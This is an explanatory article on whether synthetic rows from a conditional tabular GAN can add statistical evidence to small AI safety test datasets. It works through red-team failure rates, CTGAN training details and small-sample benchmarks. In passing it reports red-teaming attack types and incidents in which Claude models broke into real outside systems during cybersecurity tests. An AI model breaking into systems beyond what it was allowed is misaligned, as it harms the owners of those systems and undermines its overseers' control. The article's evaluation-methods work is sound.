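# Can synthetic rows from a conditional tabular GAN add evidence to scarce AI safety test data?

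## Small safety test records and what counts as more evidence

A conditional tabular generative adversarial network (CTGAN) is a neural network that learns the patterns in a table of numerical and categorical columns and then generates new rows with similar patterns. Statisticians call these rows synthetic because they come from a model rather than from observation. This method may appeal to people who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, because some of their tests are so expensive, or the failures so rare, that months of work produce only a few dozen rows. A CTGAN trained on those rows can generate ten thousand more in minutes.

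Synthetic rows make the table longer, but they don't necessarily add evidence about the AI system. The real sample is the set of n records that testers observed. The synthetic sample is the set of m rows drawn from the trained generator, and m can be arbitrarily large because increasing it requires no new tests.

### What a test record holds, and why there are so few

A safety evaluation record usually has one row per session. In red-teaming, testers attack an AI system on purpose to find out how it fails. A few rows from such an exercise might look like this (the entries are invented):

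| System | Attack type | Turns | Tester | Judged outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | role-play | 6 | 03 | pass |
| A | hidden instruction in a file | 2 | 11 | failure |
| B | role-play | 14 | 03 | failure |
| B | gradual escalation | 9 | 07 | pass |

A careful red-teaming exercise follows a written specification. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red-teaming as measurement, the specification lists the categories of attack, the minimum number of attempts in each, the intended spread of difficulty and the rule for judging a failure. The chapter also describes a trade-off that tends to keep the number of rows small. With fifty hours of testing, fifty people can each spend an hour trying many kinds of attack, or five experts can each spend ten hours building elaborate attacks of a single kind. The experts produce fewer rows, but their attacks are the ones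 hard enough to distinguish one robust system from another.

Sometimes the expensive part of a safety test is building the test environment. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated, well-defended company network. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 in model usage, and GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never got in.

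A dozen runs at $168 each cost about $2,000, so model usage was probably not the main constraint. More runs would have tested the same network again, so a claim about well-defended networks in general would still have rested on a single network.

The result was less extreme on an earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI gave three of the other models 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), but only 5 each for longer runs of up to 100 million.

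Test data can also be scarce because failures are rare, even when a tester has collected an enormous number of records. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Four of the seven were runs of the same evaluation, in which the model attacked the same real company. Dividing seven by 481 million would not give a valid failure rate, because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly and included many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking.

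Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation, in which failures were far more common. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. This gave the researchers many failures to count, but they weren't equivalent to failures in the original situation because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

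Time is the first limit on tests that involve people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. The 153 participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of the 77 people with access to language models, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, as did 5 of the 76 with ordinary internet access. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%, but both rates were near 6%, so the trial recorded only nine successes.

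Capability test data is also scarce. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, observe that specialised benchmarks now often have tens to hundreds of items per task because expert-made items are expensive. One of their examples, a set of 510 contracts labelled with the help of law students and experienced attorneys, cost an estimated $2 million.

### Two systems, sixty sessions each

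In a hypothetical test of ordinary size, a team runs 60 red-team sessions on each of two AI systems. System A fails in 4 sessions and System B fails in 1.

| | Sessions | Failures | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | about 2% to 16% |
| System B | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | about 0.04% to 9% |

The observed rate is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour. The team uses it to estimate how often the system would fail across all the sessions they might have run under the same conditions. This unknown failure rate is the estimand. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter defines it by three choices: what counts as a failure, which population of attack goals the testers draw from, and what the attacker may do. Changing any of these changes the quantity being estimated, so attack success rates can be compared only under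 certain conditions.

A confidence interval gives a range of values for the estimand. The 95% describes the method. If many teams repeated the whole study and each computed an interval, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This proportion is called coverage. The intervals in the table come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which works directly from the probability of each possible count. For System A, the upper end is the failure rate at which four or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which four or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

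The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works poorly here. For System B it gives an interval of −1.6% to 4.9%, but a failure rate can't be negative. Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated evaluations and found that even with 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider Clopper–Pearson somewhat too wide. The Wilson interval for System B is 0.3% to 8.9%, so choosing a different sound method changes little.

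Fisher's exact test can be used to check whether the failures in the table show that System A is worse. The test assumes that both systems are equally likely to fail, so any five of the 120 sessions are equally likely to be the failures. There are 190,578,024 ways to pick five sessions out of 120, and about 36% of them give a split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no difference, is therefore 0.36. A gap like the one in the table would not be unusual between two identical systems.

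By convention, researchers report a difference when the p-value is below 0.05. This threshold is meant to keep the type 1 error rate, which is how often they report a difference when there is none, at 5% or less. Even if all five failures had occurred on System A, the p-value would have been 0.057. The team would have needed at least six failures on one system and none on the other to get a p-value below 0.05.

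Suppose instead that System B had completed all 60 sessions without a failure. The usual formula would then give an error bar of zero width, as if the system could never fail. The rule of three is a better guide. With this rule, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent sessions with no failures. This limit is the failure rate θ that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 gives θ of roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Sixty clean sessions are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%. The team would need about 3,000 clean sessions to bring the limit down to one in a thousand.

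### Measuring the weight of evidence

A p-value involves only one hypothesis, that there is no difference. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observed data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. From here on, "evidential weight" means this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the data favour neither hypothesis. Multiplying the prior odds on the two hypotheses by the ratio gives the new odds.

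System B failed once in 60 sessions. That result is about 30 times as probable if the true failure rate is 2% as it is if the rate is 10%, so 60 sessions can provide substantial evidence when the rates being compared are far apart. The result is only 2.5 times as probable at 2% as at 5%.

The comparison of the two systems is even weaker evidence than it looks. The observed table is 2.7 times as probable if each system's true rate equals its observed rate (6.7% and 1.7%) as it is if both systems share a true rate of 4.2%. No other pair of rates would make the table more probable, so someone who began at even odds between these hypotheses would end up at most 73% confident that the rates differ.

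These calculations used only the counts. If sessions pass or fail independently with the same failure rate θ, any particular list of 4 failures and 56 passes has probability θ⁴(1 − θ)⁵⁶, regardless of order. The number of failures and the number of sessions therefore contain all the sample's information about θ, a property statisticians call sufficiency.

If someone writes the 60 outcomes for System A on cards, shuffles them and deals out a new list, there are 487,635 possible arrangements, all equally probable whatever the true failure rate. A person who knew only that there were 4 failures in 60 could make as many of these lists as they liked. Each would look exactly like a real test log, but a reader who already had the count would learn nothing about System A from any of them.

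The argument depends on assumptions that real records often break. For example, sessions may not be independent. Anthropic ran one test of biased reasoning as 12 scenarios with five repetitions each, or 60 rollouts per model, the same number as in the example here. Repetitions of one scenario tend to give similar results. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the standard correction would count the 60 rollouts as about 20 independent ones. If repetitions always agreed, it would count them as 12. In another of its experiments, Anthropic notes that further samples from the same actions would barely improve precision because the draws are so highly correlated.

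Failure rates may also differ between sessions. If a system fails more often in long conversations than in short ones, the column for the number of turns holds relevant information that the count of failures alone leaves out. Any serious case for synthetic rows has to start from those other columns.

### Three meanings of "more data"

People who ask for more data may want more observations, which means running more sessions. This is the dependable way to add evidence, and the number of sessions needed is easy to calculate. If the true failure rates were 6.7% and 1.7%, the team would need between 250 and 300 sessions on each system, rather than the 60 it has, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold.

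They may also want to make better use of the observations they have, as Hong and colleagues did. By a plain count of completions of the core sequence, the group with language models succeeded 0.79 times as often as the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers then fitted a Bayesian model that pooled results across all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. It gave a ratio of 1.32 for the same sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They also split the tasks into smaller steps and found that the group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

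The second analysis used the same participants as the first. Its extra precision came from including outcomes left out of the headline count and from assuming that the effects on different tasks are similar. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the narrower interval still includes 1, so the data remain compatible with no effect. The gain in precision is still legitimate, and AISI could make a similar one with The Last Ones, where it recorded how many of the 32 steps each model completed (22 on average for Claude Mythos Preview) as well as whether the model finished.

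The last meaning of "more evidence" is more rows. If each line of the two-system table appeared ten times, the table would show 40 failures in 600 sessions for one system and 10 in 600 for the other. Fisher's test would then give a p-value below 0.0001, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 2.7 to more than 20,000, even though neither AI system had changed. The calculation is wrong because it treats the copies as independent sessions. An analysis that treats synthetic rows as if testers had observed them makes the same assumption and is usually called the naive analysis.

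### The case for synthetic rows

A CTGAN does not photocopy, however, and a sensible defender of the idea can accept everything above. The defence goes roughly as follows.

Failures depend in fairly regular ways on the type of attack, the length of the conversation and the skill of the tester, but sixty sessions cannot cover every combination. Perhaps no expert tried a long role-play attack on System B, although experts tried long attacks of other kinds and novices tried role-play. A generator trained on all 120 rows, including passes, can learn how the columns are related and fill in the missing combination. Its inductive bias is the set of assumptions that determine how it fills such gaps, for instance that similar attacks have similar results. If those assumptions are right, a large synthetic sample might resemble the full population of possible sessions more closely than the 120 real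 rows do, and a failure rate computed from it might be more accurate.

On this view, the generator is similar to the pooled model in the biology trial, and the ten thousand rows are a convenient way to see what it has learned, so no one has to treat them as ten thousand sessions. The argument is reasonable, and the card-shuffling example does not refute it, because that example had only one column.

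A trial can also check whether synthetic rows add evidence. If they do, they should produce narrower confidence intervals that still contain the truth 95% of the time, or a test that detects more real differences while its type 1 error rate stays at 5%. If the intervals are narrower but contain the truth less often, the rows have made the estimate look more certain without adding evidence. The trial should compare the generator with an ordinary regression on the same 120 rows as well as with the raw count, because the regression might also beat the raw count.

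No published study appears to have used a CTGAN in this way on AI safety test records. The relevant evidence comes mostly from statistics, medicine, survey research and particle physics, where researchers have trained generators on real or simulated data and checked the results against a known answer. Findings about how error rates change when an analyst counts generated rows as observations apply directly to safety data, because the change depends on the sample, the generator and the analysis, not on whether a row describes a patient or a jailbreak. Findings about how well a generator fills gaps are less transferable, because they depend on how many records it learned from and how regular the underlying process was. A red-team table with five failures gives a generator few examples of failure to learn from and provides little evidence of how regular the process is.

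## How a conditional tabular GAN turns a small table into new rows

A CTGAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a row, and the critic scores real and generated rows. Training repeatedly alternates between adjusting the critic so that real rows score higher than generated ones and adjusting the generator so that its rows score higher. The generator never receives a real row as input, so nearly everything it learns about the table comes from the critic's scores.

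Lei Xu and three colleagues presented CTGAN at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019, and it is still in use. DataCebo, the company behind the standard implementation, released a new version on October 30, 2026. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta, 2026) describes CTGAN as a widely used baseline.

### Turning a session into numbers

The two-system table has a row for each session, with four categorical columns (system, attack type, tester and outcome) and one numerical column, the number of turns. CTGAN encodes each category as a list of 0s with a single 1, so a pass becomes (1, 0) and a failure becomes (0, 1).

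Numerical columns take more work because their values often bunch up in several places. Testers might run many short attacks of about 3 turns and many long ones of about 12, with few in between. A network that outputs a single number on one common scale can easily fill the gap with sessions that nobody would run. CTGAN therefore fits a Gaussian mixture to the column first, which means describing the values as a blend of several bell curves. Each curve, or mode, has its own mean, standard deviation and weight. CTGAN then records which mode a value belongs to and where it lies within that mode:

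α = (c − η) / 4φ

Here c is the value, η is the mean of the mode, and φ is its standard deviation. Dividing by four standard deviations puts nearly all values between −1 and 1.

Suppose the fit finds two equally common modes, a short one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and a long one with mean 12 and standard deviation 3. A 9-turn session almost certainly belongs to the long mode, so its α is (9 − 12)/12, or −0.25. A 6-turn session could belong to either. Under these curves it has about an 80% chance of coming from the long mode, and CTGAN picks the mode at random with that probability. The session's α is −0.5 if CTGAN picks the long mode and 0.75 if it picks the short one. Xu and colleagues named this step mode-specific normalisation.

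For a new row, the generator outputs a mode and an α, and the software reverses the formula to get a number of turns. The Synthetic Data Vault (SDV), DataCebo's larger library, keeps synthetic numbers within the range of the real ones by default, according to SDV's *CTGANSynthesizer*. If the longest of the 120 real sessions had 14 turns, no synthetic session would have more than 14.

### How rare failures get into the training

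The five failures would make up about 4% of an ordinary batch of rows, so a generator that never produced one would score only slightly worse. CTGAN deals with this by giving the generator an input that specifies what kind of row to produce.

The instruction is a condition vector with one slot for every category in every categorical column. The slot for the requested category is 1, and all the others are 0. With two systems, three attack types and two outcomes (leaving out the testers), the vector for "failure" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The generator receives this vector along with the random numbers, and the critic receives it along with the row.

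The network's structure does not guarantee that a generated row will match the condition, so CTGAN adds a penalty to the generator's loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The penalty is a cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the generator's output gives to the requested category. If the condition is "failure", the penalty is about 0.1 when the output gives failure a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1.

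The conditions come from a procedure called training-by-sampling. CTGAN picks one of the categorical columns, each with equal probability. It then picks a category within that column, with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the category's count. Finally it draws a real row from that category to show to the critic. When the procedure lands on the outcome column, the chance of picking "failure" is

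ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 115) = 1.61 / 6.35 ≈ 25%

instead of the 4% that the raw counts would give.

With a plain logarithm, CTGAN would never pick a category that occurs only once, because ln 1 is 0. The standard implementation avoids this by adding one to every count first, according to code quoted in the GitHub bug report *discrete_column_matrix_st from data_sampler class is always 0*. With that change, the chance of picking "failure" rises to about 27%. The effect is much larger for a category with only one record. If the team had split the five failures into four ordinary ones and one severe one, the severe failure would be less than 1% of the table but would come up about 10% of the time that CTGAN chose the outcome column.

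The generator is trained many times to produce failures, but always from the same five real sessions. The outcome column is one of four, so about 7% of all conditions are "failure". In a batch of 500 rows, the default size, about 34 rows are drawn from those five sessions, so each session appears about seven times because of this condition alone. Over 300 batches, each appears about 2,000 times.

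The condition also covers only one column at a time. CTGAN can oversample failures, or sessions with System B, but it can't oversample failures of System B, of which there is only one. That session is one of five that match the condition "failure" and one of sixty that match "System B". The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Challagundla, Dorodchi and colleagues, 2025) warns that CTGAN may struggle with relationships among several categorical columns. Comparing two systems involves two such columns, and the missing combination that synthetic rows are meant to supply (long role-play attacks on System B) involves three columns, one of them numerical.

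### What the critic compares

The losses that drive the training are short enough to write out:

- critic's loss = average score of generated rows − average score of real rows + gradient penalty
- generator's loss = −average score of generated rows + cross-entropy penalty

The gradient penalty stops the critic from lowering its loss just by making its scores more extreme. The software takes random points on the lines between real and generated rows, measures how steeply the score changes there, and adds a penalty proportional to (steepness − 1)² to the critic's loss. NHS England's *ctgan*, a version of the method written for health data, includes readable code for this step.

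If the steepness of the critic's score never exceeds one, the largest possible gap between the average scores of real and generated rows is the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one collection of rows into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. The distance falls smoothly as generated rows get closer to real ones, so the generator gets a useful signal even when its early rows are very unrealistic.

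The critic compares generated rows only with the 120 recorded sessions, not with other sessions the team might have run. A generator that reproduced those 120 rows exactly, in the right proportions, would bring the distance to zero. The objective therefore doesn't reward filling the gaps between records, and any sensible filling comes from the limits of the networks and from stopping the training early.

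The critic also scores rows in packs of ten. Packing helps prevent mode collapse, in which a generator produces little except a few kinds of row that score well. Each of those rows may look real on its own, but ten near-identical rows look quite different from ten real ones. Packing works less well for a small table, because real packs often contain exact repeats too, which makes repetition weaker evidence that a pack is fake. Ten rows drawn at random, with replacement, from 120 sessions have about a 32% chance of including the same session twice, and oversampling the rare categories raises that chance.

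### Getting back to the original proportions

Training-by-sampling shows the networks far too many failures. To generate a table with realistic proportions, CTGAN relies on an identity from basic probability. For any categorical column D with categories k,

P(row) = Σₖ P(row | D = k) P(D = k)

For the outcome column in the two-system table this becomes

P(row) = P(row | failure) × 5/120 + P(row | pass) × 115/120

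The generator supplies the conditional probabilities, which describe what failures and passes look like. The weights, which set how often each appears, come from the real counts. Because 5 of the 120 real sessions failed, ten thousand rows from a perfect generator would contain about 417 failures. The exact 95% interval for that pooled failure rate is about 1.4% to 9.5%, and generating more rows narrows it only in an analysis that wrongly treats synthetic rows as new real sessions.

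The counts only partly control the failure rate. For each new row, the standard implementation picks a column, then picks one of its categories at its real frequency. It picks the outcome column for only a quarter of the rows. For the rest, the condition is a system, an attack type or a tester, and the generator fills in the outcome itself. If the generator filled in "failure" for 8% of those rows, the synthetic table would have a failure rate of about 7% instead of 4.2%.

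Other versions of the method behave differently. canonical_sets, an open-source package built on the standard code, generates rows with an all-zero condition vector unless the user chooses otherwise. Training on a table with categorical columns never includes such a vector, so the failure rate depends entirely on how the network responds to it. NHS England's version draws training conditions at their real frequencies, without the logarithm, so only about 1% of its conditions would be "failure" for this table, compared with 7% in the standard version. It also uses packs of two. Two teams that both report using a CTGAN could therefore have trained on quite different mixtures of the same rows.

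A user can also request rows of one kind. In SDV's *Single Table Conditional Sampling*, the user specifies a condition and a number of rows, and the example requests 250 hotel guests with a rewards membership and 250 without. A safety team could likewise request 500 failures and 500 passes. Such a table may be useful for examining failures, but its 50% failure rate would come from the team's request and would not estimate how often failures occur. Weighting the failures to total 5/120 and the passes to total 115/120 would restore the observed rate.

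It also makes the comparison between systems easy to misread. A generator that had learned the table well would assign about 80% of the requested failures to System A, because four of the five real failures came from it. Readers could mistake that 80% for System A's failure rate, which is 6.7% of its sessions.

SDV fulfils such requests by rejection, which means it generates rows freely, keeps those that match and repeats. If the generator has kept the original proportions, SDV must generate about 24 rows to get one failure and about 120 to get one failure of System B, so 500 System B failures would take about 60,000 rows. According to SDV's documentation, this may be inefficient when the requested values are extremely rare. Setting the condition vector directly would be faster, but AndresAlgaba, a user of the standard implementation, reported in *Conditional sampling and cross-entropy loss*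 that the resulting rows matched the condition hardly more often than rows generated without one, even though the cross-entropy penalty had fallen almost to zero in training. The user traced part of the problem to a setting that should change between training and generation. A low training penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the generated rows match the condition, but counting the matches is an easy check.

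### Training on 120 rows

The default settings suit much larger tables. A batch has 500 rows, so each batch drawn from the 120 sessions contains every session about four times on average. When the table is smaller than a batch, the training loop in canonical_sets runs one batch per pass, or epoch, so each network gets 300 updates over the default 300 epochs. Researchers often test generators on a census table with 32,561 rows, which would give 65 batches per epoch and 19,500 updates. The generator has more than 100,000 adjustable weights whatever the size of the table.

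Training for longer, the obvious remedy, can lead the generator to memorise its training rows. In *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained several generators on 200, 400 and 600 rows of the census table and examined them at successive points in training. They measured quality by training a classifier on the synthetic rows and testing it on real ones. They measured memorisation by checking whether each synthetic row was closer to the training rows or to real rows the generator had not seen. If a generator had learned only general patterns, about half of its synthetic rows would be closer to the training rows.

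With enough data, a generator should reach good quality before it starts copying its training rows, and a careful user could stop training in between. At 200 and 400 rows, Han and colleagues found that copying began before the quality was good enough. They name CTGAN among the generators that memorised early, but elsewhere in the paper they describe GANs as less prone to copying than diffusion models and criticise them more for poor quality. On either account, a user with a small table has no setting that avoids both problems.

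A synthetic row can also copy a training row without matching it exactly. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (2024) adapts a criterion from image generation, which counts a synthetic row as a replica if it is much closer to one training row than to any other. Its experiments concern diffusion models, but *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) also reports reducing memorisation in CTGAN, with a method that monitors individual training rows. In the two-system table, the five failures are presumably most at risk, since CTGAN shows them to the critic so often. If it memorises them, the 417 synthetic failures will be the original five sessions with small changes to the number of turns or the tester. The analyst would then have the photocopied table again, but the copying would be harder to recognise.

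The generator can also fail to reproduce patterns in the real table. Pelusi and colleagues trained CTGAN on three tables, using between 1,116 and 129,668 rows, and compared the frequency of each category in the real and synthetic data. They measured the total variation distance, which for a column with two categories is the difference between the real and synthetic shares. CTGAN's average distance over the categorical columns was between 0.14 and 0.18. That average includes columns with dozens or hundreds of categories, which are harder to match, so the error in an outcome column might be smaller. But even an error of 0.04 in the outcome column would be as large as the observed failure rate, enough to double it or remove every failure from the synthetic table. Afonja, Chen and Fritz (2023), in *MargCTGAN*, likewise found that statistical accuracy deteriorated quickly as tables got smaller.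 They improved the results by adding a training term that pushes the generated columns to match the real ones.

### Comparison with other generators

CTGAN now has many competitors. TVAE, which Xu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, compresses each row into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the row from it. TabDDPM, a diffusion model, adds noise to real rows in steps and learns to remove it, so that it can turn pure noise into a new row. Other generators are language models trained on the table as text. Much simpler methods include SMOTE, from 2002, which makes a new row by taking a point between a real row and one of its near neighbours, and the Gaussian copula, which models each column separately and then links the columns through their correlations.

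In *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, Shrivastava (2026) compared these methods, except the language models, on eight public datasets cut down to between 200 and 20,000 training rows. Shrivastava fixed the hypothesis and analysis in advance, then trained classifiers on the synthetic rows and measured their AUROC on real ones. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The published scores, averaged over the eight datasets, are as follows.

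| Training data for the classifier | 200 real rows | 2,000 real rows |
|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| SMOTE | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| TVAE | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| TabDDPM | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| CTGAN | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Columns generated independently | 0.53 | 0.52 |

At 200 rows, CTGAN was barely better than a method that ignores every relationship between columns. It improved considerably with 2,000 rows but still trailed SMOTE, TVAE and TabDDPM. The best simple method beat every neural generator in 40 of 49 combinations of dataset and size, but in 81% of the combinations, the gap between the top two methods was smaller than the variation between random seeds.

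CTGAN's results varied widely between seeds. On a stroke dataset with 200 training rows, its average score over five seeds was 0.517, with a standard deviation of 0.153. Some runs must have scored well below 0.5, meaning classifiers trained on the synthetic rows learned a relationship opposite to the real one. A team that trains one CTGAN on its red-team table gets only one run, whose quality could vary this much, and couldn't tell from the synthetic rows whether it was a good one.

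The benchmark also gave the generators an advantage they would not have in a real small study. Shrivastava tuned each method over about 20 trials against a validation set that stayed at full size even when the training set had 200 rows. A team with only 120 sessions would have to take any tuning data out of those 120.

The language-model generators have a different weakness. They can produce too few rare cases, which matters when the failures of interest are rare. Pelusi and colleagues tested two language models on credit card transactions, of which 0.58% were fraudulent, so 10,000 synthetic transactions should have included about 58 frauds. With up to 100 example records in the prompt, neither model produced any frauds. One of the models produced about 9 after further training on 129,668 of the real transactions. GReaT, an older method that also trains a language model on the table, preserved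 the correlations between columns better than CTGAN on all three datasets. Han and colleagues propose a generator that has already trained on more than 800 other tables, which brings in knowledge from outside the sample.

CTGAN doesn't fail on every small table. Shrivastava also ran four clinical datasets at their natural size. On the breast cancer dataset, with 341 training rows, CTGAN scored 0.957 and real rows scored 0.984. On the heart disease dataset, with 181 training rows, CTGAN scored 0.589 and real rows scored 0.929. The breast cancer classes are very easy to separate, and even the copula scored 0.944. A red-team table could have a similarly strong pattern if, for instance, nearly every failure came from one kind of attack. With only five failures, though, such a pattern would be hard to distinguish from a coincidence, for both the team and the generator.

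## Whether generated rows can hold information the real sample lacks

A CTGAN trained on 120 sessions will probably distort some columns and memorise some rows. A future generator might do neither, but even a perfect one could not provide more evidence about the two AI systems than the sessions it learned from. It could still answer some questions more accurately than a simple count of those sessions, and physicists have measured such gains. The gains come from assumptions built into the generator rather than from new evidence, and they appear only when the simple count makes poor use of the data.

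Most of the research comes from particle physics. Physicists test theories by comparing recorded collisions with simulated ones, and the simulations take a lot of computing time. A GAN trained on simulated collisions can generate more of them several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation (Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar, 2021, *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*), so physicists want to know how much information the generated collisions add.

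### Following the evidence through the generator

Synthetic rows come at the end of a chain. The true failure rates affect what happens in the real sessions, the real sessions shape the trained generator, and the trained generator produces the synthetic sample. If θ stands for the true rates, R for the real sample, T for the trained generator and S for the synthetic sample, the probability of the whole chain is

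P(R, T, S | θ) = P(R | θ) × P(T | R) × P(S | T)

Only the first factor contains the true rates, θ. The training software uses the recorded rows, R, and random numbers, and has no access to the AI systems. T therefore does not depend on θ once R is fixed, and S does not depend on θ once T is fixed.

To find the evidential weight of the whole chain, Matchev and colleagues divide its probability under one value of θ by its probability under another. The last two factors are the same above and below the line, so they cancel:

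P(R, T, S | θ₁) / P(R, T, S | θ₂) = P(R | θ₁) / P(R | θ₂)

Only the likelihood ratio of the real sample remains. For the two-system table, that ratio was 2.7 in favour of separate failure rates over a shared one, and it stays at 2.7 however many synthetic rows the team generates. If the team discards the real records and keeps only the synthetic ones, it may lose evidence and, on average, cannot gain any.

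The data processing inequality is the general rule that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about whatever produced them. Mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about θ from seeing the data, is therefore no larger for the synthetic sample than for the real one. The same is true of Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as θ changes.

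Fisher information also sets a lower limit on the error of an estimate. For n independent sessions that pass or fail, with true failure rate θ, it equals n / [θ(1 − θ)], and no unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below the inverse of the Fisher information. If System A's true failure rate is 6.7%, 60 sessions have a Fisher information of about 964, so the standard error of an unbiased estimate is at least 3.2 percentage points. An analyst who treated 10,000 synthetic sessions as real would calculate a standard error of 0.25 points, but the synthetic sessions still have a Fisher information of at most 964.

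Matchev and colleagues illustrate the argument with the top quark, a heavy particle. Suppose a set of simulated collisions fits a top quark mass of 173 gigaelectronvolts about as well as 175. Either mass could have produced those collisions, so a GAN trained on them can't help tell the two masses apart, however many new collisions it generates.

They also tested a simple case numerically. They drew 100 points from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, fitted a bell curve to those points as a stand-in for a perfectly trained GAN, and drew m new points from the fitted curve. They used the average of the new points to estimate the true mean, and repeated the procedure 100,000 times. The variance of the estimate was 1/100 + 1/m, where the first term comes from the original points and the second from the new ones. That formula gives the following typical errors.

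| Points used for the estimate | Typical error with real points | Typical error with generated points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The error keeps falling as real points are added, but adding generated points only lowers it to 0.10, the error of the original 100 real points. A synthetic sample of the same size as the real one has a larger error, equal to that of 50 real points.

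The argument assumes that the generator has no source of information about θ other than the real sample. This assumption might not hold for the generator that Han and colleagues trained on more than 800 other tables, if some of those tables concerned similar AI systems. Any extra evidence would then come from those tables.

### Training a generator is a way of analysing the sample

Some training methods don't fit the chain neatly. For example, physicists may train a single network on simulations run with several values of θ, or build some knowledge of physics into it. Matchev and colleagues give a second proof that covers these cases too. An analyst who has the real sample can do anything with it, including training a GAN and studying its output. Every analysis that uses GAN rows is therefore also a possible analysis of the real sample, so the best analysis that uses GAN rows cannot be better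 than the best analysis of the real sample.

They admit that the theorem is a tautology, but it has practical consequences. Physicists already fit smooth curves to their data, so if a GAN has smoothed the data first, they are fitting a curve to the output of another fit. This gains nothing if the error bars are correct and gives a wrong answer if they aren't.

The paper also argues that anyone who thinks a GAN can replace a whole simulator should seriously consider training one on real collision records to increase the amount of experimental data. Few physicists would accept that, but a safety team using a CTGAN would be doing the same thing, because red-team sessions are measurements of a real system. Even physicists who defend GANs object to it. In *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) accept that a generated sample can be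 worth more than its training data, but they say that researchers cannot simply amplify experimental measurements, which probably have features nobody knows about.

A longer table can also pass for a real one without containing more evidence. *Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which one player receives n real records and must produce a longer list. The other player must decide whether the list is real. That player knows the true distribution and has unlimited computing power, but has not seen the original records. For a biased coin, a good strategy is to keep the n real tosses, add a few more from a coin with the observed bias, and shuffle. This works only if the added tosses are a small enough fraction of n. No strategy can extend the list by more than a constant factor, because anyone who could would also be able to estimate the bias more precisely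 than n tosses allow.

If a team uses the same strategy to extend a safety table from 60 real sessions to 66, the variance of the failure count is about 19% higher than for 66 real sessions. If the team extends the table to 600, the variance is about 11 times as high as for 600 real sessions, because every added session repeats whatever error the first 60 happened to contain. Axelrod and colleagues state that amplification adds no new information, though they suggest it could make the existing information easier for popular but suboptimal methods to use.

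### A hundred points worth up to five hundred

Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2021) provide the strongest evidence for synthetic data in *GANplifying Event Samples*. They drew 100 points from a distribution with two peaks, trained a GAN on them, and generated up to 10,000 new points. To measure accuracy, they divided the range into intervals that each contained an equal share of the true distribution, then compared the share of points in each interval with the correct share. They ran the experiment 100 times, each with an independent sample and a newly trained GAN.

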